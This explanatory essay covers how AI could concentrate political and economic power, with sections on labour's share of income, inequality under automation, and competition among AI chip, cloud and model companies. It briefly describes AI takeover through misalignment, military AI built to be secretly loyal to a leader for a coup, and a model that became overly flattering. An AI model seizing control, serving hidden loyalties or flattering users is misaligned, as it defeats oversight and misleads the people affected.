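# Concentration of Power Through AI and the Sharing of Its Gains

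## What does it mean for AI to concentrate power?

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI lets a few people or organisations make decisions that bind everyone else, without effective checks. This could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their operators ask, and it could leave most people poorer, or comfortable but without a say in how their society runs.

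Power is already unequal. In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Economic power is more dispersed than that figure might suggest. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, equal to roughly 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion output. Its actual share of output is smaller, because revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from others. Hadshar worries that AI could end this dispersion.

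### Human control and AI takeover

Much writing on AI safety deals with a related danger, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and seizes control for itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish this from harmful human use by how each begins. A takeover starts with misalignment, a conflict between the system's goals and those of its makers, while human misuse may start with a system that works as designed. Alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its operators want, therefore addresses takeover but may do little about misuse, because an aligned system would also obey operators who want to do harm. It could even remove a deterrent because, as Hadshar points out, people who suspect their AI is misaligned may hesitate to attempt a power grab with it, in case it turns on them.

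The boundary is blurred in practice. 80,000 Hours expects many scenarios to involve some of both, and Hadshar does not think either outcome is obviously much worse than the other. Some defences also work against both. For example, checking whether an insider has trained a model to serve him secretly is much the same work as checking whether the model has hidden aims of its own. Handing decisions to machines does not always mean losing power, either. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can delegate a great deal and keep control, as long as they can still replace the system and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

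### Power, wealth and abundance

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay for the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. By this definition a large company has power, but power concentration in the sense that matters here also requires the absence of effective checks. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, offers a practical way to judge those checks, based on whether the people affected can understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or obtain a review. If a benefits office refuses claims based on recommendations from one vendor's model, and no official can explain or overturn the refusals, the claimants are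 not helped by a rival model being on the market.

The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of it. It might lead to abundance, meaning output so large and cheap that it could end material want. Somebody would still have to distribute that output. Land, status and political power would stay scarce no matter how much AI produced.

People can therefore grow richer while losing political power. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, relying on biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over state payments, and voters go along because they are getting rich. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment among themselves.

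How bad this would be depends partly on why political voice matters. Hadshar accepts that people in such a society might live better than the richest do today, and that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to censor or torture. If political voice matters only as protection against tyranny, there would be little to object to in a benevolent ruler who could permanently guarantee everyone's welfare. But a guarantee that rests on the ruler's goodwill is weak, because the ruler could stop paying people, who would have no labour to withhold in response. Those who value self-government for its own sake would object even if the payments never stopped.

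### Who owns the income and the machines

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to owners of assets. Hadshar puts the labour share at about 50% worldwide, or roughly $50 trillion a year. Automation may lower the labour share, and the owners of AI would then receive income that now goes to households as wages.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

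A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that those three accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that the concentration had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" and that it made him somewhat uncomfortable (Fortune, 2026).

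Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama series, publish their models' trained parameters so that others can run the models themselves. These open-weight models reduce the developers' control, though anyone who wants to run one at scale still has to buy or rent compute. Market shares in AI measure how much customers depend on a few suppliers, but they don't show that those suppliers can impose their decisions on everyone else.

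### Three routes, and how they combine

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. 80,000 Hours expects AI workforces to reduce this need, so that a small group could carry out a project without persuading as many others that it is acceptable. Hadshar describes three ways this could lead to political control.

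The first route is economic. A company or country might become rich enough to buy influence or bypass existing institutions, and governments that rely on AI revenue might lose a reason to serve their citizens. At the extreme, one actor could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Hadshar treats this as speculative and lists demanding conditions: the actor would need to start with more than half of world output, forgo some gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading.

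People could also use AI to seize institutions outright. Someone with control over military AI systems could stage a coup with few human accomplices. They could gain that control by building the systems to be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or by hacking them. Seizing one institution would still fall short of Hadshar's endpoint, in which a small group makes all the important decisions about the future, because no single government decides everything today.

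The last route is interference with what people know. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy or persuasion campaigns, but some might arise without a plan, for instance if AI advisers are biased towards the companies that built them, or if events move too fast for people to follow. Hadshar calls this the least studied route and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration on its own.

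These routes are more dangerous together. Wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier to seize an institution. Controlling a government or a leading company brings more wealth and power over information. A public that cannot see what is happening cannot organise against the concentration of wealth or the seizure of institutions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between AI, states, businesses and people, similarly argues that power over what counts as fact amplifies the other kinds of power.

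Hadshar illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex AI. It gains an early lead in automated AI research and uses that lead to secure three of nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development. It also supplies the council's computer systems. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict that doing so would lead to collapse and put China ahead. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers, mostly made by the same two companies, and are told that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails without Apex's executives needing to stage a coup.

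The story shows that the steps fit together, but not that they are likely. Researchers also disagree about how much each route matters. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar put more emphasis on wealth and information than her colleague Tom Davidson, who works on AI-enabled coups. Some forces work against all three routes. AI progress could level off, or competitors could stay close enough that no developer keeps a decisive lead. Most people who are powerful today would also lose from extreme concentration, so they have reason to resist it. Some concentration might lower other risks, since a developer without rivals would feel less pressure to skimp on safety.

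### When does concentration become extreme?

Hadshar describes routes by which power might concentrate, while Stead and Hobbs give three conditions for calling the result extreme. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it.

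These conditions exclude many cases. A developer with monopoly profits has acquired power, but it has not disempowered a majority if its customers keep their votes, incomes and legal remedies. A junta that uses AI surveillance and falls after two years has disempowered people without entrenching itself. Any of the three routes could satisfy the first two conditions, but entrenchment requires something more. Stead and Hobbs suggest several mechanisms, including societies becoming unable to function without a particular AI system and leaders no longer depending on generals, officials or senior executives to carry out their orders.

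The two accounts also have different thresholds. In Hadshar's endpoint, a handful of people make every important decision, and she treats permanence as a probable consequence. Stead and Hobbs make permanence part of the definition but do not require control over everything, so purely economic domination could qualify. Ordinary power concentration is broader than either, and a national government that escapes the control of its courts for a decade would be a serious case of it.

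### How experts rate the risk

The largest recent survey of opinion on this risk uses an even looser definition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. One was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or can use powerful systems, and so increasing inequality.

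They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once on the assumption of pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The four risks with the highest mean severity were these:

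| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 18.0% is 12.1% to 24.8%. In a separate question, open to every expert and covering every risk, 23.5% put power centralisation among their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

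The 18% figure covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. The catastrophic level included global democratic collapse, but also more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, and the risk itself combined power with the distribution of benefits. The experts' written reasons show that they interpreted the question differently. One pointed to the ten largest companies' 38% share of the S&P 500 stock index, while another worried about established firms squeezing out new laboratories. Only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, and 80 claimed it for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists may be unusually worried, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that many specialists rank the risk near the top, but weak evidence of how probable it is.

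### Why the transition matters

Most people enter the transition with some leverage because they can vote, earn wages and stop work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as a way for the public to constrain a government, since officials can lose office, but notes that governments can also restrict the public and may have better AI for doing so. Labour is a different kind of protection because nobody can confiscate a person's ability to work, and an employer or an army that needs people has to take some account of them. Stead and Hobbs use the term "human redundancy" for the loss of this protection as machines take over production, soldiering and law enforcement.

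The danger is that people could lose their leverage before they have secured anything to replace it, such as an ownership stake in AI or enforceable limits on those who control it. They would then have to ask for these things with little to offer in return. If the change is fast, elections might not come often enough to help. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei also doubts whether existing institutions are ready for the power that AI will bring.

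As of late 2026, there is no transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically essential task without human help. Systems that could run farms, hospitals and chip factories with no staff would qualify, but a model that drafts a contract for a lawyer to check does not. Sienicki and Sienicki cautioned in October 2026 that many catastrophic scenarios still depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. Hadshar likewise acknowledged to 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that if AI had stopped improving then, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

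## Would automation move income from workers to owners?

How much income automation would move from workers to the owners of machines depends more on whether any essential work still requires people than on how much work AI can do.

### A model with three cases

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe an economy in one line:

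Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is total output. K is physical capital, including buildings, ordinary equipment, compute and robots. H is the cognitive work done by people, and AI is the cognitive work done by software. The inner function, G, combines H and AI into a single amount of cognitive work. The outer function, F, combines that amount with physical capital to produce output.

Growiec and colleagues assume that production requires both physical capital and cognitive work, such as a lathe and the instructions for running it. Their three cases differ in how far AI can replace people in cognitive work.

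A common formula for G makes the difference visible:

S = (βH^ω + (1−β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here S is total cognitive work, β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily AI replaces people. Production needs both people and AI if ω is negative, but AI can do the work alone if ω is between 0 and 1.

Suppose that β is one half and that H and AI both start at 1, so S is 1. AI then grows a hundredfold while human work stays the same. With ω at −1, S rises only to 1.98, and it can never reach 2 however much AI grows, because the fixed amount of human work limits it. With ω at 1, S rises to 50.5. If each unit of an input is paid what an extra unit would add to output, people receive 99% of the income from cognitive work after this growth when ω is −1, and 1% when ω is 1.

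In the mildest case, AI is a tool and ω is negative for all work. An architect with better software can design more buildings, but the software can't design them without her. AI's share of income rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero, because AI becomes plentiful while human thinking stays scarce. Physical capital's share of income stabilises, and workers receive the rest.

In the intermediate case, AI does some essential tasks alone and people remain necessary for others. Growiec and colleagues expect workers to move into the remaining tasks. For example, AI might draft every contract and search every archive while the law still requires a human judge to decide disputes. Once drafting and searching cost almost nothing, the number of cases a court can settle depends on how many judges it has, and judges become expensive. Economists call this shift in spending towards the activities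 with the slowest productivity growth Baumol's cost disease. Output rises more than when AI is only a tool, but labour's long-run share of income is similarly large.

Under full automation, AI can do every essential task and improves faster than people do, so human work becomes a negligible part of all work and labour's share of income tends to zero. People could still find work, but employers would pay them no more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

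### Why the income goes to hardware

Growiec and colleagues conclude that in this model the share of income going to physical capital, especially compute and robots, approaches 100%. The income goes to the owners of hardware rather than the owners of AI software because software is easy to copy and hardware is not. Once AI can do all the thinking, its owners can run more of it on whatever chips are available, but somebody still has to build the chips and the robots. If AI can design a million houses a day, the number built depends on the construction robots, so buyers pay mostly for the robots' time.

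AI's share of income might rise sharply, benefiting software owners, until a shortage of hardware begins to limit production. The size of this temporary rise depends on how much existing equipment AI can operate. Inequality could temporarily exceed its later level, since fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. How much of the income those companies could keep depends on the competition between them.

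The conclusion about hardware holds only if cognitive work keeps growing faster than physical capital. But Growiec and colleagues expect the two to grow at the same rate in the long run. Under their example formula, equal growth would hold physical capital's share of income steady below 100%, and part of the income would go to software. This makes little difference to workers, because labour's share tends to zero either way.

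The model includes no dates and no estimates of how large the changes would be. Growiec and colleagues left out the details of markets and household saving so they could compare taxes and payments within one simple framework.

### How much growth would make up for lost wages

A falling labour share does not necessarily make workers poorer, because total output may grow. To compare the two effects, this example uses an invented economy with output of 100 and a labour share of 60%, so wages are 60 and capital income is 40. The richest tenth of the population receives 25% of wages and 90% of capital income. Everyone else receives 45 in wages and 4 in capital income, for a total of 49. The example keeps each group's share of wages and of capital income fixed, and all figures are before taxes and benefits.

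| | Output | Wages | Capital income | Richest tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 51 | 49 |
| Output doubles, labour share halves | 200 | 60 | 140 | 141 | 59 |
| Output triples, labour share is zero | 300 | 0 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| The majority is back where it began | 490 | 0 | 490 | 441 | 49 |

When output doubles from 100 to 200 and the labour share halves, total wages do not change. The majority gains 10, all from its small holdings of capital, and the richest tenth gains 90. Most people are therefore better off, though their share of income falls from 49% to under 30%.

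With no wages, the majority lives on a tenth of capital income. If output triples, the majority receives 30, almost two fifths less than the 49 it had before. Output has to rise from 100 to 490 for the majority to get back to 49, which would take about 54 years at 3% annual growth and less than nine years at 20%. People who expect AI to produce explosive growth can therefore accept the whole argument about labour's share and still expect most people to end up richer, at least after some bad years.

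The result depends heavily on who owns the capital. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three quarters of the country's wealth, according to a report in The Tribune (2026) on a speech by the US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. If the richest tenth in the example received 75% of capital income instead of 90%, the majority would start with 55 and have 75 after output tripled and wages fell to zero, so it would gain from full automation instead of losing. But household wealth includes houses, and it is not obvious that owning a house would bring a share of the gains.

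### Would inequality keep growing?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel argue that full automation would raise inequality to unprecedented levels, and that inequality might then keep rising. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth tends to concentrate until a war or another shock breaks up their fortunes.

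Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, which kept inequality in check. Similarly, in a workshop with more hammers than workers, another hammer is nearly useless, while the workers are worth more because each is well equipped.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when their relative prices change. If it is one half, 10% more capital per worker lowers the return on capital, relative to wages, by about 20%, so owners receive a smaller share of income despite having more capital. If the elasticity is above one, the extra capital outweighs the lower return and their share grows. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. They add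 that most inventions have aimed to save labour, which would be odd if labour were not the scarce input.

Under full automation, robots could be operated and repaired by other robots instead of workers, so an additional robot would still be useful even if there were already millions. Capital could then accumulate without greatly reducing its return, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

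Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to estimate how unequal automation would make incomes. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as income from capital replaced wages.

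Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to rise, because poorer people own little of what automation would make more valuable. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Homes make up roughly half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and they contribute nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares are more likely to benefit, but some 42% of Americans owned none in 2022, and the Gini coefficient for shares in public companies is well over 0.9. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel suggest 0.95 as an example of where the Gini coefficient for income might settle, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

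If saving rates and returns differed between families, inequality would keep growing. If two families started with equal fortunes, and one fortune grew at 5% a year and the other at 8%, the second family would be about four times as rich after 50 years. Today such gaps close partly because founders of new companies build fortunes that overtake old ones, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI starts the new companies. Access to the best investments may also narrow. The share of American corporate capital held by private firms, in which small savers usually cannot invest, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

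This last part of the argument is weaker than the rest because it assumes that differences between families last for generations, with no large shocks to wealth and no strong redistribution. Trammell and Patel themselves point out that AI might make it easier to value private companies or to pool small savings, which would narrow the gap in returns. The claim that income would follow the ownership of capital depends only on full automation and the present distribution of assets.

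### The tasks that are hard to automate

Critics have mostly questioned the assumption of full automation. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht's reply to Trammell and Patel, notes that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution well below one, too low for Piketty's spiral. Trammell and Patel rely on the same estimates to reject Piketty's account of the past, so the estimates do not directly contradict their argument. Because the estimates come from economies that needed workers throughout production, they cannot show what would happen in an economy that needed none. They do show how large a break with the past Trammell and Patel's argument requires.

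The economist Charles Jones gives a reason the break might be slow to arrive. In a 2026 working paper, which Growiec and colleagues draw on, he calls essential tasks that are difficult to automate "weak links". If a product takes ten steps, each requiring an hour of human work, and AI does nine of them instantly and for free, a worker can produce ten times as much. Output is then limited by how fast people do the tenth step, and further improvements in AI add nothing until someone automates that step too. Because the other nine are free, whoever does the tenth is in a strong position to ask for higher pay.

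Trammell and Patel accept this reasoning. They write that if labour were still a bottleneck for some important goods, demand for it would soar and its share of income might even increase. The disagreement is about whether the last tasks will remain unautomated. Trammell and Patel think automating all work would be so valuable that it is hard to believe it will never happen. High pay for the remaining tasks would also make them the most profitable ones to automate next. But people may keep doing some tasks, even if machines could do them, because customers want a person or the law requires one. Barr expects AI to be more likely to help people than replace them in some kinds of work, including work that depends on judgement, relationships or creativity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* (2026).

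Weak links protect the total paid to labour better than they protect any particular worker. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to rise substantially in jobs made up of hard tasks, and to fall to the running cost of the machine in jobs that AI can do completely. Their model assumes that displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, but a 50-year-old translator may not be able to retrain as a surgeon. If too few people can do the remaining work, those few will collect most of the gains. It is also unclear who they would be. Growiec and colleagues suggest that a shortage of robots could temporarily favour manual workers over desk workers, since manual work may take longer to automate.

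So the weak-links argument is a good reason to doubt that labour's share of income will collapse soon after AI becomes able to do most jobs. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a collapse once AI can do all of them, because no weak links would remain.

### The falling labour share in the United States

Workers' share of American output is already at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Barr cited this figure at Yale University in November, and news reports of his speech described it as labour's share of national income. However, it covers only the nonfarm business sector, which accounts for about 76% of GDP and excludes government, non-profit organisations and households. The bureau also estimates self-employed people's labour income by assuming that they earn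 as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

The bureau initially estimated workers' share at 52.9% for the second quarter, down from 53.7% in the first (Daily Sabah, *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low*, 2026). A week before Barr spoke, it published 53.0% for the third quarter and called that the lowest on record (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). That can be right only if the bureau had since raised its second-quarter figure above 53.0%. The 52.8% is therefore probably out of date, though a difference of a few tenths of a point does not affect the trend.

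AI cannot explain most of the fall in labour's share. According to Barr, as reported by Asianet Newsable, the share stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001, some two decades before companies started using generative AI. Barr acknowledged that measurement problems account for part of the fall, but said that a clear decline remains after adjusting for them. He blamed technological change, market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power. McGeever (2026), in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, adds globalisation, which moved relatively well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad.

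The decline has been especially steep over the past year, but the bureau's figures do not show whether AI caused it. Labour's share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit rose by 1.4% across the business sector, while prices rose by 4.7%. Labour's share of output therefore fell by about 3% of its previous level, or nearly two percentage points. Automation can produce such a gap by holding labour costs down, but so can anything that lets firms raise prices faster than wages, such as higher energy prices or less competition.

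Comparing places can bring us closer to an answer. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowered labour's share of income across European regions. This supports the direction of the argument, but the AI in the study still needed people to work with it.

Even a clean measurement of AI's effect today would not show which of the three cases lies ahead, because AI's share of income rises at first whether AI remains a tool, automates some essential tasks or automates all of them. Labour later recovers in the first two cases. Neither a falling labour share nor a stable one would therefore prove whether workers will eventually lose everything.

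### Jobs and young workers

Employment has changed less than the labour share. Barr found little evidence in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (July 2026) that AI had displaced workers across the economy as a whole. The official productivity figures are compatible with this. In the year to the second quarter, nonfarm businesses increased their output by 2.5%, while total hours worked still rose slightly, by 0.2%.

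Studies of local or occupational effects disagree. Ruan (2026) reviews several in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that AI adoption reduced employment across American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Albanesi and colleagues found that European occupations more exposed to AI gained employment, mainly in skilled work, though their data predate generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers took up chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed in the first years.

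Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could in principle do or assist many of its tasks. As Ruan points out, this does not mean that employers will adopt AI or use it to replace anyone. One occupation may lose jobs because AI takes over its work, while an equally exposed one gains jobs because AI makes its workers more useful.

The clearest warning signs concern people at the start of their careers. Barr reported some evidence that AI had made it harder for young workers to enter certain occupations, citing research by economists at Anthropic. By November he saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, particularly younger and less experienced workers. He expected this to happen fastest in tasks with clear rules and predictable results, which make up much of junior office work.

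In experiments, AI has helped weaker workers most. In one that Barr describes, college-educated professionals completed writing tasks 40% faster with AI and the quality of their work rose 18%, with the largest improvements among those who had done worst without it. But making beginners more productive does not necessarily create more jobs for them. If one junior analyst with AI can do the work of three, a firm will hire fewer junior analysts if its clients want no more analysis than before, and more if cheaper analysis attracts enough new clients.

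Youth employment can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. When companies slow their hiring, people looking for a first job suffer most, since most people who already have jobs keep them. To attribute a decline to AI, researchers have to compare young workers in exposed occupations with young workers in other occupations and with older workers in the same occupations. Even then, something else may have affected the exposed occupations at the same time, such as a slump in hiring by technology companies after years of rapid growth.

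Automation may also cut workers' income without showing up in employment figures. Growiec and colleagues note that some people may be willing to work at any wage. If many are, workers could lose most of their income to AI through lower pay while the unemployment rate barely changed.

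## Will a few AI companies keep the profits, or will competition spread them?

The companies that build AI models compete hard with each other, but their suppliers of chips and data centres face much less competition. A few companies could therefore keep most of the profits from AI even if no model developer becomes a monopolist.

### From chips to applications

AI products depend on a chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips and TSMC makes them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits onto silicon. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with the chips and rent out computing time, which developers use to train and run models. Other companies build applications on these models, such as a program that answers questions from a shop's customers.

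The first three layers are concentrated, since a few companies account for most of the chips, the compute and businesses' use of models. Applications are too varied to form a single market, but ChatGPT alone has over 900 million users, according to *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026).

Several companies work in more than one layer. Google designs chips, rents out computing time, trains models and uses them in its search engine. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, points out that competing models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. A hospital that can choose between three models still depends on one company if all three run in that company's data centres.

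### Market share, profit and control of compute

A company with a large market share can still make little profit, because market share measures sales. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with a scenario for 2045, in which the world economy has grown by 10% a year to $672 trillion. Four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion, about 15 times what Walmart or Amazon takes in today. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, roughly that of an American grocery shop, so each earns $100 billion, a profit that Apple and Google can already match. With a margin of 30%, the four would together earn $12 trillion, or nearly 2% of world output.

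In the 1% scenario, prices barely cover the energy and compute needed to run the models, so most of the revenue goes to suppliers. If only a few companies sell chips and computing time, they could raise their prices and collect the profit that developers lost to competition. Goldstein and Salib, whose argument covers only the market for models, acknowledge this possibility. They agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, although AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia.

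In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing four possible futures, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Frontier developers collect large profits only if models stay distinct and expensive to build. If models are interchangeable but still expensive to build, the profits go to infrastructure owners, and if they are interchangeable and cheap to build, more goes to application makers. Specialised models could also earn lasting profits in industries with valuable private data. Chip and compute providers do well in all four futures.

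Control of compute can give a company power even if renting it out earns little profit. When capacity is scarce, a cloud company can decide which developers get to train a large model.

### Why a few companies might pull ahead

The oldest argument for concentration concerns the cost of training. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, and two companies would split the total quantity Q into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is:

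C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run. One company could supply 100 billion answers for $2 billion. Two companies that each trained a model would spend $3 billion in total to supply the same number. The company with more customers can spread its training costs over more answers and charge less than the other. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argued that parts of the supply chain were already monopolies or oligopolies.

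Chips and electricity are also scarce, and Marciniak notes that rich companies can reserve them years ahead. Better access to compute leads to better models, which attract customers, and their payments finance the next data centre. Customers may supply data that improves the model and brings in still more customers.

Ties between cloud companies and developers, such as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, could strengthen these advantages. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and artificial intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over competitors' models. Customers may find it hard to leave once they have adapted their data, security procedures and staff training to the company's products.

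### How long leads last

So far, no developer has stayed ahead for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

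These figures overstate the turnover among companies, because a developer's new model often replaces its own old one. For example, the first five models on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, and four of them came from OpenAI. Two or three companies taking turns could account for all seventeen changes of lead.

Open-weight models put competitive pressure on the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so open-weight models do not seem to be closing the gap.

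Four months may also be too low. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Even an eight-month lag would give a developer much less time to charge high prices than nineteenth-century railway companies had.

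Some of this competitive pressure could disappear for political reasons. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Western customers would lose a cheap alternative if those companies stopped publishing their models or governments restricted the models' use.

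Prices have fallen quickly as well. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens, the units of text a model reads. GPT-5, a more capable model released that August, cost $1.25. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes the decline to both stronger competition and greater efficiency. Price cuts that come from efficiency are weak evidence about market power, since even a monopolist usually lowers its price somewhat when its costs fall.

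### The dispute over natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive but argue that its cost should be compared with the size of the market. In the earlier example, if customers wanted a trillion answers instead of 100 billion, one company would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion between them, so duplicating the training would add only 9% to the total cost. Their real figures are rough: about $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion a year to run ChatGPT, and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025.

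Goldstein and Salib also argue that catching up is much cheaper than leading. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a considerably better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made the training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's method without paying for the research again.

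One reason for the difference is that training methods improve. By one estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. The other reason is that capability rises slowly with compute. For example, if performance grew with the tenth root of compute, a company using a tenth as much compute as the leader would still reach 79% of its performance, and doubling performance would take about a thousand times as much compute.

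Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data gives the leading AI companies much of an advantage. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress depends more on engineers who can design good problems than on the number of customers. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became too flattering. The argument is strongest for mathematics and programming. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data might become important for work that is harder to check, such as an electrician's repairs.

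Their comparison of training costs with revenue is less convincing, because technology alone does not determine training costs. If better models win customers, each developer has more reason to spend on its next model as the market grows. Spending on training and research could then grow as fast as revenue, and the market might never have room for more than a few leading developers. Cheap imitation would limit what they could charge for older models but would not help anyone else reach the frontier.

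The industry's history partly supports both sides. In 2017 Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and computers to dominate the field. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway, though they needed investment from large technology companies. Barnett (2026) also sees competition at every layer, both between the large platforms and from specialised developers, and finds little basis for antitrust action at this stage.

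### How many customers need the best model?

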